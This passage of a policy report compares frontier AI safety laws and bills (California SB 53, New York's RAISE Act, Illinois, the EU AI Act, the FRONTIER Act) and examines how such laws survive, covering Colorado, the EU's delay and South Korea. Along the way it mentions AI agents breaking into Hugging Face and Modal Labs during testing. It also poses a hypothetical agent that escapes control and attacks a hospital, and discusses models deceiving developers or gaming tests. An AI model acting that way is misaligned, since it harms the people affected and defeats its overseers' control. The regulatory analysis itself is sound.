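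A Massachusetts bill offers a way to separate the effect of company consent from that of unity among campaigners. Anthropic, Encode and the Secure AI Project supported the Senate's version, while OpenAI objected and preferred a requirement like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Enacting the Senate's version over OpenAI's objection would show that a state can pass such a law without the consent of one of the largest developers, but not that it can do so without any developer's support.

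Division among opponents may matter as much as unity among supporters. Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but praised the "measure of legislative restraint" in SB 53, according to AI News. In Congress, the nine opponents in the invented example would be Republicans who preferred federal rules with preemption to the current state laws. Leicht argued that the conflict between the tech right and Republican populists gives outsiders a chance to find such votes. If the populists won, Republicans might agree with each other more, and outsiders would have less room to bargain.

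The next Congress will provide a clearer test, because the new bills would set a federal floor, which removes the main dispute among supporters. If nearly all Democrats back a bill and it still fails for lack of Republican votes, unity will not have been enough. If it passes, Republican support will be part of the reason.

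## What rules and institutions would govern advanced AI?

Minimum federal standards for frontier AI could range from a duty to publish a safety plan to a regulator that can take a model off the market. The three state laws, the EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act contain most of the parts a working system would need, but none has strong versions of all of them.

The table compares them. The state columns use the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed. The last column uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan's office published. Trahan's November revision also leaves stronger state laws in force and lets the government block dangerous models.

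| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 for the strictest duties | Over 10^26 |
| Company size for the main duties | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $500 million revenue a year | Over $500 million revenue a year | No test | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years |
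| Safety framework | Published | Published, in detail | Published | Duty to assess and reduce risks; framework under the code of practice | Published; regulator sets the minimum content |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule | 24 hours |
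| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, under a general EU directive | No |
| Outside checks | Developer discloses any it used | Developer discloses any it used | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators under the code; the Commission can test models | Yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Emergency orders; wider power in the revision |
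| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Frameworks and audits a year after enactment |

### Who has to comply

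Legislators combine a compute test with a size test so that the heaviest duties fall on frontier companies that can afford to comply. The California and New York laws have the same scope apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Both laws count the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the initial training, which partly answers Ball's complaint that older thresholds missed reasoning models.

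It doesn't prevent the drift described earlier, which could be fast. Ball puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If that means the same ability needs only one fifth as much computing each year, a model as capable as one just over the American thresholds today would fall below them next year and below the EU's the year after.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official could therefore exempt companies as the industry grew, but could not extend the law to a small, efficient and dangerous model without a new statute.

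Under the size tests, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on research but sold nothing would also escape the main duties in all three states. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, but it covers only developers that exceed both the spending and the revenue figures, so the same laboratory would escape that bill as well. It would still have to report incidents.

### Safety frameworks

A developer writing a safety framework must decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. In the three states, the framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's risk thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must then follow its framework or face a fine.

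The weakness, again, is that the developer writes the commitments. SB 53 sets no particular standards for them, as the staff analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out. A developer could weaken a commitment later, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the case for starting with structured transparency, which builds up the evidence that later rules will need without freezing a technology of great economic and scientific value. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. A low score against an outside list of principles doesn't prove that a law works badly, but the analysis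 raises a fair question about whether disclosure is enough when the harm could be catastrophic.

The EU relies less on developers' own promises. Its AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a provider could fully follow its own framework and still break the law. The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course by having a regulator set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

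### Incident reports

Incident reports let an authority warn others and notice patterns that no single company can see, but their usefulness depends heavily on what counts as an incident. In the three state laws, unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, with a catastrophe defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The only incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

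The July break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs therefore probably didn't qualify on the basis of harm. They may have qualified as deception, depending on what the agents did to OpenAI's own controls and how much this added to the risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so any loss of control of a frontier model would count. That would include near misses, which aviation regulators have collected for decades because they are much more common than crashes. But the July text doesn't define "loss of control", so a regulator could receive thousands of reports about models that ignored an instruction.

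The three states require all frontier developers to report incidents, but the fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

### An incident in 2027

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue sells its model in all three states and in the EU. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers learn that an agent the company was using internally has escaped its control and broken into a hospital's network. The attack delayed an operation, and a patient was seriously injured. The table shows whom the company must tell.

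| Recipient | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Police or another suitable public safety authority, if lives are still in danger | 24 hours | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. |
| New York's frontier AI office | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU AI Office | 5 days for a cyberattack, under the code of practice | Saturday 6 March |
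| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

A developer can't gain time in New York or Illinois by waiting for its own investigation to finish. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's 72-hour reporting period begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's law has the same trigger. California's 15-day period begins when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the period started.

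The EU deadline depends on the harm. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. If the attack had crippled the hospital, the report would be due on Wednesday 3 March. A company that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, must still report "without undue delay" under the Act.

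No federal AI law would require the company to notify the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would add a requirement to report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If the agent had broken into the hospital without hurting anyone, the company might not have had to report to any of the three states.

A federal floor could spare companies most of the duplicate reports about a single event without overriding any of the three state laws. Each law allows or requires a state agency to designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's own. A company can then comply by following those rules, though it would still have to send New York a copy of its report.

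### Whistleblowers

A regulator that relies on a company's reports also needs to hear from employees when the company fails to report. California forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to those who use it, and inform directors every quarter.

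California's main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a product team who happens to find a hidden test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

California's statute already has the same anonymous channel as the Illinois law, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the channel as an advance on California. The Illinois law is weaker in that it omits California's rules on legal fees and the burden of proof. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

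The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but the July text would not protect the jobs of employees who did so. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls this odd because the bill creates the channel for such reports. It also describes whistleblower protection as the best-designed part of the June draft, where the protection covered the whole industry. Restoring it would be one of the easier ways to strengthen the bill.

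### Who checks the developer's work

An outsider can check whether a developer kept its promises, or whether the promises are good enough. Illinois's yearly audit checks only whether the developer kept them. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

The FRONTIER Act has both kinds of check. Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit. Those that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions were adequate. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer in the hospital example, with revenue of $2 billion a year, would probably need only the audit, because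 its three-year total would exceed $5 billion only if it had earned nearly as much in earlier years.

The bill defines "adequate" precautions more loosely than the word suggests, accepting them if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion could then have a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, since the expected loss is only $50 billion. Supporters of the definition can say that every safety regulator weighs benefits against risks at some point. But the benefits go mostly to the developer and its customers, while a disaster could hit anyone.

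Under both the Illinois measure and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But an evaluator that writes a harsh report could still lose next year's contract. Suppose a licensed evaluator has four clients that each pay $10 million a year. A lenient report keeps one client's $10 million but risks the licence, which brings in $40 million from all four. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 25%.

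The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Lawsuits would add little pressure because, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, verifiers would have broad immunity except when wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

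Better evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

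The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the rechecking mattered most. Rechecking is also harder for AI, because a second team can measure smoke from the same chimney more easily than it can repeat a judgement about a model's dangers. Still, a regulator could adopt this arrangement for AI by charging developers a levy and assigning the evaluators itself. The main practical obstacle is that very few organisations can do the evaluations.

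Anthropic and OpenAI have recently agreed to give outside evaluators more access than any American law requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

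Evaluators with this access can see how staff use unreleased models, which an auditor reading documents once a year would easily miss. But the companies chose the evaluators and negotiated the terms, and they can decline to renew the agreements. A law could preserve the access without leaving these decisions to the companies.

### The power to stop a model

None of the three states can stop a developer from releasing or using a model that the developer's own tests show to be dangerous, as long as the developer files the required documents. In the EU, by contrast, if a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk, and can restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it.

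Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July version of the FRONTIER Act let developers decide whether to release seriously threatening models. The bill's emergency power applied only to a catastrophic risk that was "present or impending", so a regulator that merely thought a model too risky would have had to wait. The November revision includes a wider power to block models, which partly meets this objection.

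Such powers can also take effect too late. Withdrawing a model from sale doesn't stop the company from using it internally, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. A power that starts at release would not have prevented the July break-ins, which happened during testing.

### Fines and liability

For the developer in the hospital example, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.05% of annual revenue. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois could cost $3 million, or 0.15%. The EU maximum of 3% would be $60 million. Fines under the FRONTIER Act would reach $60 million after 60 days, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

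A company has a financial reason to obey if the expected fine is larger than the gain from disobeying. This developer earns about $38 million a week. If delaying a launch by one week would cost it a tenth of that, or $3.8 million, a guaranteed fine of $1 million would not make the delay worthwhile. The EU's maximum fine would, even if the company had only a 10% chance of paying it, because the expected fine would be $6 million. A public lawsuit by a state attorney general could also deter the company, since it could frighten customers and investors much more than the penalty itself.

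Unlike a fine, liability provides compensation for the people harmed. The New York and Illinois laws give victims no new right to sue over violations, but all three states leave existing rights in place. The injured patient could therefore still sue for negligence and might use the company's published framework as evidence of what it had promised. The patient would have difficulty proving that the company's carelessness, rather than the hospital's poor security, caused the injury. New York's law expressly allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible.

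A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would instead protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. This would remove much of the pressure on developers to be careful, in exchange for a document whose quality they would largely control.

### The agencies

Someone has to read the reports, test the models and notice when a company misses a deadline. The table compares the main public bodies that do this work or would have to.

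| Body | Staff and money | Can demand information? | Can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal 2024 | No | No |
| New York's frontier AI office | Developers pay its costs; the law sets no size | Yes | No |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Yes, and it can test models | Yes, through the Commission |
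| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | No | No |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under voluntary agreements and publishes guidance. The June 2026 executive order did not give the government power to compel tests. The order did call for binding directives, but those concern the defence of the government's own computers, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

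Congress has considered establishing CAISI in law, which would make it harder for a president to abolish. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have done this, giving the centre a director and the task of writing voluntary standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A House Science Committee text (2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within 60 days, in the same institute that houses CAISI. A statute would not by itself give the centre the power to enter a company.

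The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The commentary *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July text creates this post in one line of its definitions, then gives it a long list of rules to write. Three sets of rules are due within 180 days. A new office that still had to hire its staff would struggle to meet that deadline and would probably rely on AI companies for technical advice.

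New York put its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Governor Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and the office can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It can add reporting requirements, and it charges large developers for its running costs, so legislators can't cut its funding as easily as they could for an agency that depends on the state budget. The office itself can fine developers only $1,000 a day, for failing to register or giving false information. The attorney general must go to court to seek larger penalties.

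California relied on existing offices instead of creating a specialist one. Its Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports, and the attorney general enforces the law.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the four bodies in the table, but its staff also promote AI adoption and help to apply the rest of the Act, so the number working on frontier risks is far below 125. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help in assessing those risks. The UK institute has a large technical team but no legal right to see a model. Ministers' amendment to the cyber security bill could change that.

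A good regulator needs both authority and staff who understand AI systems, and no government has yet combined the two on a large scale. Money alone may not be enough to hire such staff, because AI companies can pay researchers several times a public salary.

### Disclosure or prior approval

A disclosure rule lets a developer release a model whenever it chooses, as long as it publishes its assessment, while a prior approval rule makes it wait for permission, as a drug company does. The case for disclosure is that it is quick, keeps officials from deciding which products people may have, and doesn't require the government to know more about a model than its developer does. The case for approval is that disclosure may warn the public about a danger that nobody can then prevent.

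Whether reviewing AI models is worth the delay depends on how often reviews prevent large accidents. Suppose, hypothetically, that a regulator reviews 20 models a year and each review delays about $300 million of benefits. The reviews then cost $6 billion a year, so they are worth it if they prevent at least one $60 billion accident every ten years. Nobody knows whether accidents that large would happen that often or whether reviewers would catch them, and people's different guesses explain much of the disagreement.

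A government can also combine the two by letting developers release most models after disclosure and requiring approval only when a test finds a specified dangerous ability. This approach depends on choosing good tests, and a developer might train a model in ways that improve its test results without removing the danger.

### Government or private evaluators

Government evaluators don't need to please a client, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that a private firm may not have. But a single agency can be slow, understaffed or subject to political pressure, and if its methods are wrong, everyone relies on the same flawed results. Private evaluators can hire faster and try different methods, but they have an incentive to please whoever hires them.

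Licensing is a compromise, since officials supervise a few evaluators instead of testing every model. Nat Purser of AVERI praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. AVERI works on auditing, so it has relevant expertise and an interest in the field's growth. Licensing can work only if officials can recognise a bad audit, so the government needs its own technical staff.

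### Court order or agency order

Anthropic's leaked draft required an agency to persuade a judge before it could block a model. Under this approach, a president can't easily use the power to punish a company that has annoyed the White House, and the agency has to set out its evidence. Mowshowitz preferred to let the agency act at once and have the developer challenge the order afterwards. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also have let companies challenge a blocking decision in federal court, though the senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

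A ten-day block would cost the developer with $2 billion in annual revenue at most about $55 million. If the harm at stake is $1 billion, the block is worth it when the chance of harm during those ten days is above 5.5%. But the same reasoning would justify a wrongful order against a small company that could not survive ten days without sales. An emergency order that expires after a week or two unless a judge extends it would limit both the risk of acting too late and the damage from a wrongful order, while giving the agency time to prepare its evidence.

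### Amodei's outline and private governance

Amodei's November outline would apply earlier in a model's development than the state laws do. Besides requiring risk assessments and outside testing, it would put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, which would give evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model could influence its successor.

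The outline deals with internal use, where the summer's incidents began. But the waiting period would be difficult to write into law. If it applied only to a model at least 50% better than the last one on some agreed measure, a developer could build two models in a row, each 25% better than the one before, and improve by 56% in total without triggering the wait. A regulator could prevent this by measuring improvement over a fixed period, but it would still have to choose a measure that developers couldn't manipulate. The people best placed to design such a measure mostly work for the companies or for the evaluators that have agreements with them.

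Ball's private governance proposal would leave more of these decisions to the competing private bodies described earlier. The standard of care they enforce could include testing a model's resistance to manipulation, watching for illicit requests, and giving the government early access to look for national security risks. Ball adds that developers may break antitrust law if they share safety information directly with each other, so they need a private body or the government to act as a go-between.

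The FRONTIER Act borrows the idea of private bodies under government supervision but makes them compulsory for the largest developers, so a careless one could not stay out. Compulsion also removes Ball's test of whether the system is any good, since developers would have to use it even if the checks were expensive and useless. Ball answers that several bodies should compete so that governments can find out which methods work. That would take years and require a public authority that could tell whether a body was attracting clients by being efficient or by being lenient.

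## Do AI laws last once they are passed?

A legislature can later postpone, weaken or repeal any of these rules, and opponents who lost the vote often keep asking it to. Opponents can also press for a small budget for the regulator, seek guidance that interprets the law narrowly, or ask a court to strike the law down. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, the European Union postponed part of its AI Act, and South Korea has generally not imposed fines during the first year of its law.

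### What makes a reform last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms for years after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks and cut the top income tax rate to 28%. Later Congresses raised the rate and added new breaks, and few organisations had enough at stake in a simple tax code to stop them. The airline deregulation of 1978 lasted much better. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, so airlines that wanted protection again had no regulator to ask. Airlines also built their networks around open competition.

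Patashnik concluded that reforms endure when they break up the institutions behind the old policy and when organisations come to depend on the new one. This could happen with an AI law. Suppose one costs a developer $10 million to prepare for and $1 million a year afterwards. Repealing it before the developer prepares saves both the $10 million and the yearly cost. Two years later, the developer has already spent the $10 million, so repeal saves it only $1 million a year and spares new rivals the preparation cost. Auditors would also lose clients. Opponents therefore have the most to gain from repeal between a law's passage and the date it takes effect.

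The comparison is loose, because many of Patashnik's cases took benefits away from particular industries, while AI laws mostly add duties.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205 in May 2024. The act required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

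Colorado legislators failed to agree on a revision of the state's AI Act in spring 2025, and in a special session that August they settled for delaying its start to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued, arguing that the act violated its freedom of speech, and the Justice Department joined the case. On 14 May Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

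The new law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It relies mainly on telling people when automated technology affects a decision about them and giving them ways to challenge the result. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift of focus from the technology to its effects on people. That description is generous, because although a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may still get an explanation, the employer has much less reason to look for bias beforehand.

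The lawsuit probably wasn't the main cause of the repeal, since the governor's doubts and the first postponement came earlier. But *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that xAI's suit was still keeping enforcement of the replacement suspended, even though it challenged the earlier act. Meanwhile, the attorney general was preparing detailed rules, with a hearing on 26 October. Colorado could therefore start 2027 with a new law that is in effect but not enforced.

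*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal against state AI laws still mentioned the repealed act in July.

### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with codes of conduct. The binding rules stayed in the Act, which the European Parliament approved by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. Its duties were to take effect in stages, with the last starting in August 2027.

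Requests for delay grew as those dates approached. In June 2025 Poland suggested a pause, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* reported that the chief executives of 46 companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Mercedes-Benz, then asked for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, or as safety components of products.

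On 4 July a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, answered that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period". On 19 November the Commission itself proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The civil liberties group Liberties blamed lobbying by large technology companies and by the American, Danish and German governments.

Parliament backed its own version of the delay by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026. It approved the final text on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Many of those who abstained wanted a weaker Act rather than the original dates. The conservative ECR group abstained because the text did not simplify enough, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed a new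 ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people.

The changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start six days later. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* and from EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces the EU governments' announcement.

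| Duty | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test programmes for new AI systems ("sandboxes") | August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on tools for non-consensual nude images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
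| Original list of banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The legislators also exempted machinery from direct application of the Act, leaving the Commission to add equivalent requirements under machinery law. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products will count as high-risk.

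The executives did not get their pause in the rules for general-purpose models, so the rules that matter most for frontier developers remained intact. This fits Patashnik's argument, because those rules had been in force for almost a year and most large developers had signed the code of practice, while the high-risk rules had not begun. But legislators tend to give the most burdensome duties the latest starting dates, and such duties would attract opposition whenever they began.

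### Was the postponement justified?

The best defence of the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and a company that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. On the original timetable, companies would have had to comply two months before any standard existed.

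A delay was avoidable even without the standards, however. General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and the Commission has not requested any. Instead, the Commission refers developers to the code of practice, which offers less legal certainty than standards would but gives them something to work from.

Critics think the delay rewarded lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with what the industry had requested. DigitalEurope, a trade association, wanted high-risk duties delayed until at least 12 months after the standards appeared, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. The two campaign groups estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to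 “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) also complains of corporate influence.

The matching demands don't prove that lobbying caused the delay, since the standards bodies really had missed their deadlines. The final law also sets fixed dates, unlike DigitalEurope's request. If the duties had waited for the standards, slow drafting would have postponed them further, and company employees sit on the drafting committees.

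A stronger criticism is that the 16-month delay may permanently exempt high-risk systems sold in the meantime. Under the Act, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the tool ever having to meet the new requirements.

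The new dates may not hold either. Giving companies the 12 months DigitalEurope wanted would require publishing all the remaining standards this month. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that Brussels has only delayed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. People who share that view have good reason to ask for further changes before December 2027.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned an IAPP event in July 2025 that a long delay could deprive the EU AI Act of "the momentum it needs to work". A year later he helped get a postponement through Parliament, and defended it as a way to give companies legal certainty while keeping the Act's structure.

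### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, making South Korea the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law (Yoo 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the act's three parts: transparency about AI products and content, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields.

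South Korea's government promised a grace period of at least a year for its AI law. The US International Trade Administration says the grace period suspends investigations as well as fines, except in exceptional cases. The pause in investigations may matter more, because the fines are small and the ministry learns much less about who is breaking the rules without investigations. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* reports that a company that fails to label AI-generated content faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,400), which is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that brings in a trillion won.

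By September, companies had sent the ministry's support desk 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Many companies were still unsure how to label content or whether their systems counted as high-impact, even though the ministry had published detailed guidelines.

Legislators began proposing amendments almost at once. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would instead loosen the law by removing the labelling duty when AI only helps with simple edits, such as colour correction.

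The grace period is due to end in January 2027. On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend it (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). The federation argued that fining companies before the government had settled the detailed criteria would cause confusion. Smaller firms and start-ups also said they were not ready.

The queries support part of that argument. But some uncertainties disappear only when an authority decides a real case, and a grace period without investigations produces very few such decisions. The government could instead begin investigating while limiting fines to companies that ignore a warning. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised South Korea's approach as a model for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). A company that such laws regulate might well like one that starts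 without penalties, so its praise is weak evidence of how well the law protects the public.

### State laws in court

American opponents can also challenge AI laws in court, which doesn't require winning over a majority of legislators. Trump set up the Justice Department's task force to bring such cases, but in Colorado and Minnesota the department supported lawsuits that xAI had already filed.

Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, and xAI is fighting the ban in court. In August 2026, the US Justice Department backed xAI in a statement of interest, a filing that lets the federal government give its view without becoming a party (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). As of 20 August, the judge had not decided whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*,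 2026). The EU had put a similar ban into law less than a month earlier.

| State law | Main challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's limits on election deepfakes | A video maker, later joined by X | Judge struck them down in August 2025 |
| California's duty to describe training data | xAI | Judge refused to suspend it in March 2026 |
| Colorado's AI Act | xAI | State replaced the act before a ruling |
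| Minnesota's nudification ban | xAI | No ruling by 20 August 2026 |

None of these cases concerns a frontier safety law. The training-data case is the closest, because California's SB 53 also makes developers publish information, and a developer could argue that this is compelled speech. xAI made that argument against the training-data law, and a court refused to suspend the law, which is mildly encouraging for SB 53's defenders. But the refusal is not a final judgment, and a higher court could disagree.

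### Enforcement so far

No court is known to have fined a developer under SB 53 in its first 11 months. The first prominent accusation of a violation came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework, saying that it required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that the company did not think this one could.

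State attorneys general have also used much older laws. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI for unfair and deceptive trade practices, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). Repealing every state AI law would not end those cases. The federal government is preparing to use general law too. In November the Justice Department created another task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).
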